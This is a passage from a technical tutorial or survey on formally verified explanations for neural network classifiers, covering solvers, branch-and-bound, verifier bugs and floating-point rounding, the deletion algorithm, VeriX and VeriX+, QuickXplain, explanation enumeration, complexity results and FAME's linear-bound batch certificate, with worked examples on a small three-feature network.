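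For the small network at ε = 0.8, with feature 2 fixed, the solver has to find x1 and x3 between 0.2 and 1 that make logit A at most 0.5. It can return x1 = x3 = 0.2, the counterexample from the previous section. With feature 1 fixed instead, it needs 1 + y ≤ 0.5, where y is the output of the undecided neuron. This is impossible because the ReLU constraints require y ≥ 0 whether the neuron is on or off, so {1} is sufficient.

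Two kinds of solver do this work. Mixed-integer programming solvers handle linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical statements with arithmetic, so they can treat "y = z or y = 0" as two alternatives.

The time needed for exact checks grows quickly. Queiroz and colleagues trained networks with 16 neurons in each hidden layer on five tabular datasets and measured how long a mixed-integer solver took to explain a fixed sample of inputs. The table gives the total time in seconds for their baseline.

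| Data set (number of features) | Two hidden layers | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass (9) | 5.8 | 39.0 | 217.9 |
| Heart-Statlog (13) | 9.7 | 69.5 | 3,317.6 |
| Australian (14) | 32.2 | 149.9 | 6,156.1 |
| Hepatitis (19) | 4.5 | 15.9 | 463.5 |
| Auto (25) | 12.6 | 56.4 | 387.3 |

Going from 32 hidden neurons to 64 increased the time by a factor of about 31 to 344. The number of features explains little of this, since the data set with the most features had the smallest increase.

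### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound combines the speed of linear bounds with the exactness of a solver. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole box. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. If not, the verifier picks an undecided neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. It bounds the margin in each case and splits again any case whose bound is still not positive. It also searches for counterexamples and stops if it finds one.

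In the small network, with feature 1 fixed and ε = 0.9, the linear bound with α = 1 gave −0.3 for the margin over B. One split repairs it:

- If the neuron is off, its output is 0 and the margin is exactly 0.5.
- If the neuron is on, its output is z and the margin is 0.5 + z. Since z is at least 0 in this case, the margin is at least 0.5.

Both cases have a positive bound, and every input in the box belongs to one of them, so the claim holds for the whole box. The proof needs the condition z ≥ 0 because without it, the "on" case would again allow x2 = x3 = 0.1 and give −0.3. The β in α,β-CROWN stands for the technique that adds such conditions to the linear bounds.

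A better slope would have made that split unnecessary, but some positive margins can't be proved positive with any choice of slope. Suppose the predicted class has a constant logit of 2.5, and its rival has the logit ReLU(p + q) + ReLU(p − q), where the features p and q range from −1 to 1. The rival's logit never exceeds 2, so the margin is always at least 0.5. But each neuron's input ranges from −2 to 2, so the upper line for each ReLU is half its input plus 1. The two lines add up to p + 2, which can reach 3, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.5. No other straight line would help, because any line that lies above the ReLU at both ends of the interval also lies above this one in between.

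The verifier first splits on the sign of p + q. When p + q is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and the upper line for the other neuron reaches at most 2, so the rival's logit is at most 2. When p + q is at least 0, the bound on the rival's logit is still 3, so the verifier must split again on the sign of p − q. The rival's logit is then 2p if both neurons are on and p + q if only the first is on, and both values are at most 2. The proof takes three cases for two neurons, and in the worst case n undecided neurons require 2ⁿ cases.

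Mixed-integer solvers face the same problem, since they too branch on the binary variables. For any fixed pattern of "on" and "off", the network is linear and the lowest margin is easy to find, but the number of patterns makes the full problem hard. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, a result that Bassan and colleagues credit to Guy Katz and others in 2017. A proposed counterexample is quick to check by running the network on it, but no known method can always quickly find one or show that none exists. Finding the smallest explanation is harder still. Refaeli and colleagues note that in the worst case it takes exponentially many queries, each NP-hard.

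These are worst cases, and verification is usually easier in practice. A neuron whose input keeps the same sign throughout the box never needs a split, and shrinking ε or fixing more features leaves fewer neurons undecided. The leading tools in the 2026 competition combined linear bounds with branch-and-bound on GPUs. α,β-CROWN came first, with Vibecheck close behind.

But some queries remain hard to settle. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of six image classifiers trained to make robustness easier to prove. α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 images for each classifier, with every pixel free and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It left 2,994 of the 60,000 queries unsettled, including 14.33% of those for one classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Fixing some pixels shrinks the region and can make a query easier, but a single explanation needs many queries.

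### Proved, refuted or undecided

For each query, the verifier may prove that every margin stays positive, find a counterexample, or reach no conclusion. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* encodes these results as 1, −1 and 0. A complete verifier never returns 0 if it has unlimited time, but in practice verifiers run with a time limit, so even a complete one can leave a query undecided.

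Soundness, a separate property, means that a verifier never reports a proof of a false claim. A program that always answers "undecided" is sound, though useless. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it confirms every true claim. By that definition, a program that searches for adversarial examples and reports "proved" whenever it finds none is complete, because a true claim has no counterexamples to find. It isn't sound, because it may miss a counterexample.

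Interval and linear bounds are sound but incomplete. Suppose the true lowest margin is m and the verifier computes a lower bound b ≤ m. If b is positive, m is too, so the proof is correct however loose b is. If b is zero or negative, m could still be positive, so the bound doesn't settle whether the predicted class keeps the highest logit.

A loose bound can add features to an explanation but cannot make its guarantee false. If the verifier cannot prove that a feature may vary, the search keeps it fixed, and fixing an extra feature never breaks sufficiency. For example, on the original small network at ε = 0.9, a verifier that always uses α = 1 can prove that {1, 2} is sufficient, because with x2 fixed at 1 the neuron's input is x3, which is always positive, and the margin is at least 0.6. When the search tries to free feature 2 as well, the bound drops to −0.3, so feature 2 stays fixed.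 Feature 1 has to stay fixed too, because (0.1, 1, 0.1) is a counterexample for {2}. The search ends with {1, 2}, which guarantees class A but isn't minimal, since {1} is enough.

*FAME* gives an idea of how many extra features linear bounds leave in explanations of real networks. It first finds a sufficient set with linear bounds, then tries to shrink it with Marabou, a verifier that can check ReLU networks exactly. For a convolutional network trained on MNIST digits, the average set shrank from 122.09 to 113.53 pixels. For the other three networks in the comparison, it shrank by less than one pixel. The linear bounds may have been nearly exact for these three, or Marabou may have been unable to settle many of the harder queries, and the averages are consistent with both explanations.

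### When two logits tie

A margin of zero means that the predicted class and a rival share the highest logit. Software usually breaks the tie by returning whichever class comes first in the list, so the prediction may or may not change. Requiring a strictly positive margin avoids this ambiguity. If ties were acceptable, the empty set would also be sufficient for the small network at ε = 0.5.

Papers differ on whether a tie counts as keeping the highest logit. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) counts a margin of zero as a counterexample, and *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* requires a strictly positive bound. Bassan and colleagues accept equality in their definition for simplified networks. *FAME* states the property with a strict inequality, but the certificate it computes also accepts a bound of exactly zero. An exact tie at the worst input of a trained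 network should be rare, so the difference probably has little effect on published explanations. Anyone who wants the guarantee as defined here can reject a bound of zero.

### Bugs in verifiers

The argument that loose bounds are harmless holds only if the program computes its bounds correctly. Errors in the bounds are hard to notice because the answer "proved" usually comes with nothing to check, whereas anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

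Zhou and colleagues tested whether verifiers' proofs are correct by planting counterexamples. They trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting ordinary attacks nearby, which produced 206 hidden counterexamples. Any verifier that reports a proof for one of these regions must be wrong. The test exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Zhou and colleagues also recall that Marabou appeared to verify every query in one benchmark of the 2023 competition, until the organisers traced the result to problems with an external solver. A similar error might have caused the contradictory pair of explanations that Marabou produced for the aircraft network N2_9, but nobody has shown this.

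The 2026 competition deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and awarded 10 for a right one. Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN, which settled 3,164 queries. These counts include cases where a tool reported a counterexample but didn't supply a valid one, so not all of them are false proofs. The organisers hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

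### Rounding

Even a bug-free verifier usually proves its claim about a network that computes with real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. In an example from Szász and colleagues, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The result also depends on the order of operations, which can vary between machines or even between runs on the same machine. The deployed network is therefore a slightly different function from the one the verifier analysed.

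Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this gap can produce false guarantees. They found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims about a network that others had trained. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for the real-number network but unsound for the deployed one. They confirmed this on leading verifiers, using networks they had designed to behave differently once deployed.

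In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) reports experiments on how much this matters for an ordinary network. The certificates use a different bound, a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the margin can change as the input moves. The class is safe if the margin at the observed input exceeds this constant times ε. Distance is Euclidean and every feature is free. The certifying program used exact arithmetic, so the network's rounding was the only source of error.

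For three image classifiers, Murray found certified inputs that the deployed network classified differently from a nearby input, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii researchers normally use, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search around the certified test images found no such pair.

The result changed when Murray deliberately altered the weights, adding a very large constant to the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. This barely changes the network in exact arithmetic but greatly magnifies its rounding errors. The altered digit classifier's accuracy was 98.33%, down from 98.40%. The program certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, and 24 of these certificates were false. For the altered classifier of colour photographs, 370 certificates (7.9%) were false. These are minimum counts, because the searches could have missed others.

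The same reasoning applies to abductive explanations, because each one depends on proofs that the margin stays positive. Rounding is unlikely to change the class that an ordinarily trained network predicts when ε is around 0.05 and the lower bound is well above zero. A bound of 10⁻⁷ deserves much less trust. Even a large bound does not protect a user from someone who supplies a network built to exploit rounding, because the verifier checks only the real-number version.

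Murray accounts for rounding soundly by adding a proven limit on how far the rounded outputs can stray from the exact ones anywhere in the region, and requiring the margin to exceed that limit as well. The method works for dense networks and takes milliseconds per input. It covers Euclidean balls, so using it for explanations would require adapting it to boxes in which some features are fixed.

Rounding also makes some counterexamples doubtful. Near the boundary between two classes, a verifier and the software that runs the network can give different answers about which logit is higher. The organisers of the 2026 competition therefore ran every reported counterexample through one fixed version of the software. If the input lay inside the region and the outputs missed the condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported it still received full points, but the organisers didn't use that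 counterexample as evidence against tools that had reported a proof.

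## Finding a minimal explanation by freeing features in turn

A verifier tests one set of features at a time, and an image of 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ sets of pixels, so a search for an abductive explanation needs a rule for choosing which sets to test. The simplest rule, the deletion algorithm, needs one verifier query per feature.

### The deletion algorithm

The algorithm keeps a set S of fixed features and shrinks it.

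1. Put every feature in S and choose an order in which to go through them.
2. Take the next feature i and ask the verifier whether S without i is sufficient within ε.
3. If the verifier proves that it is, remove i from S, so that i stays free from then on. If the verifier finds a counterexample, leave i in S.
4. When every feature has had its turn, return S.

The idea is older than neural network verification. As Huang and Marques-Silva note, Chinneck and Dravnieks used it in 1991 to find minimal sets of constraints that contradict each other.

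The returned set is sufficient because S starts as the full feature set, which is sufficient, and the algorithm removes a feature only when the verifier proves that the remaining features are sufficient.

The returned set S is also minimal. When the algorithm tried to free a feature i in S, the verifier found a counterexample that agrees with the observed input on every other feature still fixed at that point. Later steps only free more features, so the features fixed then include all of S, and the counterexample agrees with the observed input on every feature of S other than i. S without i is therefore not sufficient. Since this holds for every i in S, one pass through the features is enough.

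With n features, the algorithm makes n queries. Each query may involve several margins, so an image with 784 pixels and ten classes can require up to 784 × 9 = 7,056 lower bounds. If the verifier leaves a query undecided, the feature stays fixed, and the explanation is sufficient but may not be minimal.

### Why the order matters

In the small network at ε = 1, the region is the whole domain. Two different orders give two different explanations.

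| Step | Order 1, 2, 3 | Order 2, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First query | {2, 3} is sufficient, so free 1 | {1, 3} is sufficient, so free 2 |
| Second query | {3} fails at (0, 0, 1), so keep 2 | {1} is sufficient, so free 3 |
| Third query | {2} fails at (0, 1, 0), so keep 3 | The empty set fails at (0, 0, 0), so keep 1 |
| Result | {2, 3} | {1} |

Both results are minimal, but one is twice as large as the other. Of the six possible orders, the two that begin with feature 1 return {2, 3} and the other four return {1}.

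The gap can be much wider with more features. Suppose logit A is x1 + ReLU(x2 + … + xₙ − (n − 2)), logit B is still 0.5, and every feature of the observed input is 1. The small network is the case n = 3. Fixing feature 1 is always enough, but if the algorithm tries to free feature 1 first, it succeeds and then has to keep all the others. With 784 features, it would return 783 of them instead of one.

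Some order of freeing the features always leads to a smallest explanation. For any abductive explanation E, the procedure returns E if it tries the features outside E first. Each of those queries succeeds because all of E is still fixed, and every later query fails because E is minimal. E is not known in advance, so programs have to estimate which features matter least and free those first.

### How VeriX and VeriX+ choose the order

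*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) ranks features by sensitivity. It changes one feature at a time, runs the network again and records how far the predicted class's score falls. It sets the pixel to zero for traffic signs, but for handwritten digits, whose background pixels are mostly zero already, it turns dark pixels bright and bright pixels dark. It then frees the least sensitive pixels first.

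They tested this on MNIST digits at ε = 0.05 and on GTSRB, photographs of German traffic signs, at ε = 0.005, using the Marabou verifier with a limit of 300 seconds per query. For comparison, they also ran the search with a random order, and with linear bounds alone in place of Marabou. The table gives the average number of fixed pixels and average time per image.

| Order and verifier | MNIST (784 pixels) | GTSRB (1,024 pixels) |
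|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, Marabou | 180.6 pixels, 175 s | 357.0 pixels, 854 s |
| Random, Marabou | 294.2 pixels, 157 s | 383.5 pixels, 814 s |
| Sensitivity, linear bounds | 330.8 pixels, 106 s | 385.2 pixels, 858 s |
| Random, linear bounds | 467.4 pixels, 100 s | 400.2 pixels, 816 s |

On MNIST, the better order removed 39% of the pixels and took about 11% more time. Replacing Marabou with linear bounds eliminated the entire gain. The differences on GTSRB were much smaller. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the smaller ε, which lets linear bounds resolve most queries, so a complete verifier adds little.

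The sensitivity ranking ignores ε. Setting a pixel to zero may change the network's output a lot even if a change of 0.01 would hardly matter. VeriX+, a successor that Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, corrects this. Wu and colleagues published the latest version at AAAI in 2026. For each feature, VeriX+ lets that feature alone vary within ε and computes a lower bound on the predicted class's logit. It tries to free the features with the highest lower bounds first, since varying them lowers the logit least. FaVeX, the system in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, uses another order.

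Both rankings score each feature separately, so they may not reflect how features act together. In the small network at ε = 1, changing any single feature can lower logit A from 2 to 1 but no further. All three features tie, and a program that breaks ties by feature number would free feature 1 first and return {2, 3}.

### Freeing features in batches

If the features are tested in a good order, most queries succeed, at least early on, so freeing features one by one is wasteful. VeriX+ offers two ways to test them in batches.

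The binary search splits the ordered list of features in half and checks whether it can free the whole first half at once. If so, it frees that half and checks the second. Whenever a half fails, it splits that half and repeats the procedure, down to single features. This gives the same result as one-by-one deletion. If a set is sufficient with a whole batch free, it stays sufficient when some of the batch is fixed again, so deletion would have freed each of those features too. A failed batch query shows only that at least one feature in the batch must stay fixed.

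How many queries binary search needs depends on how many features have to stay fixed. With 1,024 features, of which only the last in the order has to stay fixed, it needs 20 queries, two for each of ten halvings. It needs only two if every feature can be freed. If every feature has to stay fixed, binary search needs more queries than deletion. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of queries k(n) for n features then satisfies k(2m) = 2k(m) + 1 and k(2m + 1) = k(m + 1) + k(m) + 1, starting from k(2) = 2 and k(3) = 4. For 784 features this gives 1,295 queries, against 784 for deletion.

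QuickXplain, which Junker published in 2004 for problems with too many constraints, also halves the list. The difference comes when the first half fails. Binary search goes straight into that half, but QuickXplain first checks whether it can free the second half while the first stays fixed. It can therefore free late features before early ones, and so escape a bad order. In the small network at ε = 1, with the order 1, 2, 3, it runs as follows:

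- Freeing 1 and 2 together fails.
- Freeing 3 succeeds.
- Freeing 1 as well fails.
- Freeing 2 instead succeeds.
- Freeing 1 in addition fails, so the result is {1}.

Deletion with the same order returned {2, 3} in three queries, while QuickXplain found the smaller explanation in five. The fifth query was unnecessary, because the counterexample from the third already rules out freeing feature 1. Wu and colleagues give a worst case of 2(n − 1) queries for their version, reached when every feature must stay fixed. That would be four queries for this network, but QuickXplain took five, so the true worst case must be higher. If every feature can be freed, their version needs ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 queries, or ten for 784 features.

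Freeing features in batches is rarely worthwhile for inputs with few features. Huang and Marques-Silva also proposed using QuickXplain, but their first tests suggested that it would need more queries than deletion on the five-feature aircraft networks, so they used deletion.

VeriX+ also speeds up the individual queries. It checks the rival classes in order of their logits at the observed input, highest first. A query fails as soon as one rival is found that can outscore the predicted class, and the runner-up is the most likely to do so. On the convolutional network for traffic signs, this ordering alone reduced the average time from 1,898 to 1,313 seconds.

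Wu and colleagues compared the old and new systems on the first 100 test images of each data set, leaving out images for which no pixel needed fixing. They set ε to 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for the other two image sets. TaxiNet estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre of a taxiway using camera pictures, and IMDB is a collection of film reviews. The table shows the average explanation size and time.

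| Network | VeriX | VeriX+ with binary search | VeriX+ with QuickXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 186.7 pixels, 92 s | 179.5 pixels, 28 s | 179.0 pixels, 32 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 105.7 pixels, 439 s | 100.8 pixels, 42 s | 100.6 pixels, 47 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 529.4 pixels, 615 s | 333.6 pixels, 150 s | 333.4 pixels, 196 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 569.0 pixels, 1,898 s | 355.8 pixels, 251 s | 355.3 pixels, 330 s |
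| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 588.9 pixels, 438 s | 465.8 pixels, 239 s | 465.7 pixels, 317 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664.8 pixels, 1,617 s | 553.5 pixels, 371 s | 552.8 pixels, 482 s |
| TaxiNet, transformer | 150.2 pixels, 749 s | 91.2 pixels, 378 s | 91.0 pixels, 405 s |
| IMDB, transformer | 20.0 words or word pieces, 161 s | 15.0, 37 s | 15.0, 42 s |

Nearly all of the reduction in size came from the new order. QuickXplain, which rearranges the features as it runs, reduced the explanations for the convolutional GTSRB network from 569.0 to 506.0 pixels with the old order, but by an average of only half a pixel with the new one.

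These networks are small. The fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten neurons each, and the GTSRB networks distinguish only the ten most common signs. Even with VeriX+, the explanations contain about a third of the 1,024 pixels for GTSRB and about half for CIFAR-10. The IMDB figures look better partly because the test left out every review whose explanation had 50 or more words or word pieces.

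In a separate comparison, Wu and colleagues counted queries. On the convolutional MNIST network, where explanations averaged 82 pixels, QuickXplain with the new order made 211 queries per image, instead of the 784 that one-by-one deletion would have made. On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, where explanations averaged 489 pixels, it made 985 instead of 1,024. It still took less than half as long as deletion there, probably because it replaced many slow proofs with a few large ones and many quick counterexamples. A 2024 method by Izza, Huang and others, which starts a new binary search for each feature it has to keep, made 5,219 queries on the CIFAR-10 network.

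Explanation size also depends on how the network was trained. Adding adversarial examples to the training images reduced the average explanation for correctly classified MNIST digits from 177 to 128 pixels, and the share of digits for which no pixel had to be fixed rose from 4% to 52%. Wrong predictions had larger explanations than correct ones, so a large VeriX+ explanation can be a sign that the prediction is wrong.

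### Contrastive explanations

Each failed query returns a counterexample, and VeriX keeps one for every feature in the explanation. For a handwritten 1, some pixels in the explanation ruled out an 8, and others ruled out a 5 or a 2. Many of these pixels lay in the black background, because the network relies on the absence of white pixels there.

A counterexample shows that changing certain features can alter the class. A set of features C can alter the class if some input within ε of v agrees with v on every feature outside C and gets a different class. C is a contrastive explanation if it can alter the class and no proper subset of it can.

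In the small network, at both ε = 0.8 and ε = 1, changing features 1 and 2 together or features 1 and 3 together can alter the class, but changing features 2 and 3 together or any single feature cannot. The contrastive explanations are therefore {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

The deletion algorithm also finds contrastive explanations by starting with every feature free, fixing one at a time, and freeing it again if no counterexample remains.

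The two kinds of explanation determine each other. A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that contains at least one member of each. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. The proof has two halves:

- A set S is sufficient exactly when changing the features outside S cannot alter the class. That means no contrastive explanation lies entirely outside S, so S contains a feature from each of them. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations.
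- A set C can alter the class exactly when the features outside C are not sufficient. That means no abductive explanation lies entirely outside C, so C contains a feature from each of them. The minimal sets that can alter the class are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations.

In the small network, where the abductive explanations are {1} and {2, 3}, the minimal sets that contain at least one feature from each are {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

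### Listing every explanation

This duality allows a program to find every explanation of both kinds without testing every set. Huang and Marques-Silva propose adapting MARCO, an algorithm that lists minimal sets of contradictory constraints. It works as follows:

1. Find a set S that contains a feature from every contrastive explanation found so far, but does not contain the whole of any abductive explanation found so far.
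2. Ask the verifier whether S is sufficient.
3. If it is, run the deletion algorithm from S to get an abductive explanation.
4. If it is not, the features outside S can alter the class. Shrink them to a contrastive explanation.
5. Repeat until no set meets the conditions in step 1.

Step 1 uses only the lists, not the network, so an ordinary logic solver can do it. Each round produces a new explanation, because S contains no known abductive explanation and includes at least one feature from every known contrastive explanation.

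The list is complete when the search stops. Suppose an abductive explanation E were missing. By duality, E contains a feature from every contrastive explanation, and because E is minimal, it contains no other abductive explanation. E would then meet the conditions in step 1, so the search would not have stopped. If a contrastive explanation were missing, the set of all features outside it would also meet those conditions.

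On the small network at ε = 1, four rounds are enough:

| S | Verifier's answer | New explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | Counterexample (0, 0, 0) | Contrastive {1, 3} |
| {3} | Counterexample (0, 0, 1) | Contrastive {1, 2} |
| {1} | Sufficient | Abductive {1} |
| {2, 3} | Sufficient | Abductive {2, 3} |

A fifth set would have to contain feature 1 or both of the others, and the list already covers both cases.

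The method needs at least one step for each explanation it lists. The classifier that needs ten "yes" answers out of twenty has 184,756 abductive explanations for an input where all twenty are "yes". It also has 167,960 contrastive ones, since changing any eleven answers flips the class. A user can stop the search early and keep the explanations found so far. Huang and Marques-Silva did not run the listing on their aircraft networks.

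### How hard it is to find the smallest explanation

The program can also use hitting sets to find a smallest explanation. In each round, it picks a smallest set that contains a feature from every contrastive explanation found so far. If the verifier proves that set sufficient, it is a smallest explanation, because every sufficient set must contain a feature from each of those contrastive explanations. If not, the counterexample yields a new contrastive explanation, and the program tries again.

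Wu and colleagues chose a heuristic order for VeriX because such methods often fail to finish on large networks and images. Complexity theory gives a reason to expect this. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares the difficulty of two questions across three kinds of classifier, all with yes/no features and no limit on distance.

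| Question | Linear classifier | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

For a linear classifier, it is enough to rank the features by how strongly each favours the predicted class and check the top k. For a ReLU network, checking a single set is coNP-complete, because the set is sufficient exactly when no counterexample exists, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. Asking whether any set of k features is sufficient adds a search over sets, which puts the question in Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a machine could solve by guessing a solution and then consulting a solver for NP problems. Researchers strongly believe that Σ₂ᵖ contains problems harder than any in NP.

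The deletion algorithm avoids the second layer of difficulty because it finds a minimal set, which may not be the smallest. It still needs hard queries, but only one per feature.

Accepting a set that is nearly the smallest may not make the problem much easier. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) studied a probabilistic version in which fixing the set must preserve the predicted class with probability at least δ. For 1/2 ≤ δ < 1, deciding whether such a set of at most k features exists is complete for NP^PP, a complexity class in which checking a guess requires counting over possible inputs.

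They also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. With 784 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 400. A guarantee that loose would be almost useless, since returning every feature is always within a factor of 784. These results apply to the worst case and don't determine how close a program can get on a particular image.

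### Measuring the distance from the smallest explanation

Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, compute that distance for each input. Their program runs two searches in parallel. The deletion algorithm's current set gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest explanation, and a search for small contrastive sets gives a lower bound.

The lower bound comes from duality. If changing one feature alone can alter the class, every sufficient set contains that feature. If changing a pair can alter the class but neither feature can do it alone, every sufficient set contains at least one of the two. The smallest explanation therefore has at least as many features as

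(number of such single features) + (size of the smallest set that contains a feature from every such pair).

The two parts can be added because the pairs contain none of the single features. Finding the second number means solving the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. A fast greedy method gives an answer at most twice the true minimum, so half of that answer is a lower bound.

In the small network, no single feature can alter the class, and the pairs that can are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Feature 1 is in both pairs, so the lower bound on the size of an explanation is 1. If deletion returns {2, 3}, the user knows that this explanation is at most twice the smallest size. If it returns {1}, the bound shows that no smaller explanation exists.

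The searches also help each other. Deletion can skip any feature that has to stay, and once it frees one feature of a pair, it must keep the other. The program also saves queries by reusing counterexamples. After a failed query, it sets the free features to the counterexample's values and tests whether changing one more feature alters the class. If it does, that feature has to stay fixed too. Such a query varies only one feature, so the verifier can usually answer it quickly.

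Bassan and Katz tested the program on two networks with hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons, one trained on MNIST and the other on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They chose the 100 images from each set on which the network was least confident and allowed an hour per image. The free pixels could take any value, so the guarantee covered the whole domain.

On MNIST, the program settled 40.4% more features within the hour than a reimplementation of the method of Ignatiev and colleagues, and its explanations were 9.7% smaller. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound averaged 1.61 on MNIST and 1.19 on Fashion-MNIST, so the explanations were on average at most 61% and 19% larger than the smallest ones. The Fashion-MNIST ratio may make the method look better than it is, because explanations there were larger, and a set that contains most of the pixels cannot be many times larger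 than the smallest.

Bassan and Katz also tried grouping neighbouring pixels into segments and freeing or fixing each segment as a whole. Every run then finished within the hour, and they found the explanations easier to read. But the bound relative to the smallest set of individual pixels was much looser, particularly on MNIST, because fixing a segment fixes all of its pixels, including those not needed for the guarantee.

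## Freeing many features at once with linear bounds on the margin

The binary search in VeriX+ can free a batch of features with one query, but it takes features in an order fixed in advance, and every query calls a slow exact verifier. *FAME* (Formal Abstract Minimal Explanation) replaces most of those queries with arithmetic. It computes a linear bound for each rival class and uses the coefficients to work out how many features can vary together before the proof fails. "Abstract" refers to abstract interpretation, a theory of sound approximation that includes these bounds.

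### Why separate checks cannot be combined

Features that each pass the test alone cannot always be freed together, so testing them separately on parallel processors to save time, then freeing all that pass, can give an invalid explanation. In the small network at ε = 1, each feature passes alone because logit A never falls below 1 when only one feature varies. This method would therefore free all three features and return the empty set, but the region with only features 1 and 2 free already contains the counterexample (0, 0, 1).

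A program can safely fix features in parallel, because if freeing a feature lets a counterexample into the region, that counterexample stays there when more features are freed. The program can therefore run many adversarial attacks at once, which are quick gradient-based searches for counterexamples, and fix every feature whose attack succeeds. In the small network, once feature 1 is free, attacks on features 2 and 3 succeed at (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), so the program can fix both.

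A yes-or-no answer about feature 2 does not show how much varying that feature reduces the margin. Testing a whole batch requires this amount for each feature.

### The batch certificate

Linear bounds provide it. Call the rival's logit minus the predicted class's logit the rival's lead. It is the logit margin with its sign reversed, so the predicted class dominates when every rival's lead is negative. For each rival j, the verifier computes coefficients such that

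rival j's lead at x ≤ w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, for every x in the region.

Let sⱼ be the value of this bound at the observed input v. If feature i can range from lᵢ to uᵢ, the most that it can add to the bound is

costⱼ(i) = the larger of wᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) and wᵢ(lᵢ − vᵢ).

For a set F of features to free, the certificate is

Φ(F) = the largest value, over all rivals j, of sⱼ + the sum of costⱼ(i) for i in F.

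If Φ(F) is negative, the features outside F are sufficient. Let x be any point in the region that agrees with v outside F. Moving from v to x changes the bound on rival j's lead by wᵢ(xᵢ − vᵢ) for each i in F. Each change is at most the feature's cost, so rival j's lead at x is at most sⱼ plus the costs of the features in F. That total is negative for every rival, so the network predicts the same class at x as at v.

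One backward pass through the network gives the coefficients of the linear bounds. From these, the program computes how much freeing each pixel can lower the bound on the margin over each rival class, for a total of 7,056 values per MNIST image. It can then test any batch of pixels by adding up their values.

In the small network, B's lead is 0.5 − x1 − ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1). At ε = 1 the two extreme slopes for the ReLU's lower line, α = 1 and α = 0, give the following:

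| Bound on B's lead | Value at (1, 1, 1) | Costs of features 1, 2, 3 | Batches it certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 − x1 − x2 − x3 (slope 1) | −1.5 | 1, 1, 1 | any one feature |
| 0.5 − x1 (slope 0) | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 3, or both together |

With slope 0, the program can free features 2 and 3 together, which leaves the smallest explanation, {1}. With slope 1, it can free only one feature. Freeing feature 1 leaves the other abductive explanation, {2, 3}, while freeing feature 2 or 3 leaves a pair that is sufficient but not minimal.

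For a general slope α, the bound at (1, 1, 1) is −(0.5 + α) and the costs are 1, α and α. The bound certifies {2, 3} when 2α < 0.5 + α, that is, when α < 0.5, and {1} when 1 < 0.5 + α, that is, when α > 0.5. So the slope determines which explanation the program finds, although it carries no information about the network's behaviour. Programs usually choose the slope by rule of thumb. *Introducing DECOMON* (Ducoffe, 2025), a presentation of the bounding library that FAME uses, describes a choice of heuristics and tuning schemes that aim to keep the lines close to the neuron's true output.

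### Ties and useless bounds

The certificate printed in *FAME* also accepts Φ(F) = 0, so it allows ties. In the small network at ε = 0.5, B's lead is −1.5 at the observed input, and freeing each feature adds 0.5 to Φ. Freeing all three gives Φ = 0, so the printed test accepts the empty set as an explanation despite the tie at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Requiring Φ(F) < 0 fixes the proof.

Loose bounds are a more serious problem in practice. In the earlier classifier, the predicted class has the constant logit 2.5 and its rival has the logit ReLU(p + q) + ReLU(p − q), with p and q between −1 and 1. The best linear bounds on the ReLUs give an upper bound of p − 0.5 on the rival's lead. At the observed input p = 1, q = 0, that bound is 0.5, while the true lead is −0.5. Because the bound is positive even with no feature free, the program can't free any features, although the predicted class wins everywhere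 in the region.

The certificate also works for discrete features, since it needs only a lowest and a highest value for each. If a feature can be only 1 or 4, the program lets it range over the interval from 1 to 4. The guarantee then also covers the values in between, so it still holds for 1 and 4, but the program may have to fix more features.

### Choosing the largest batch

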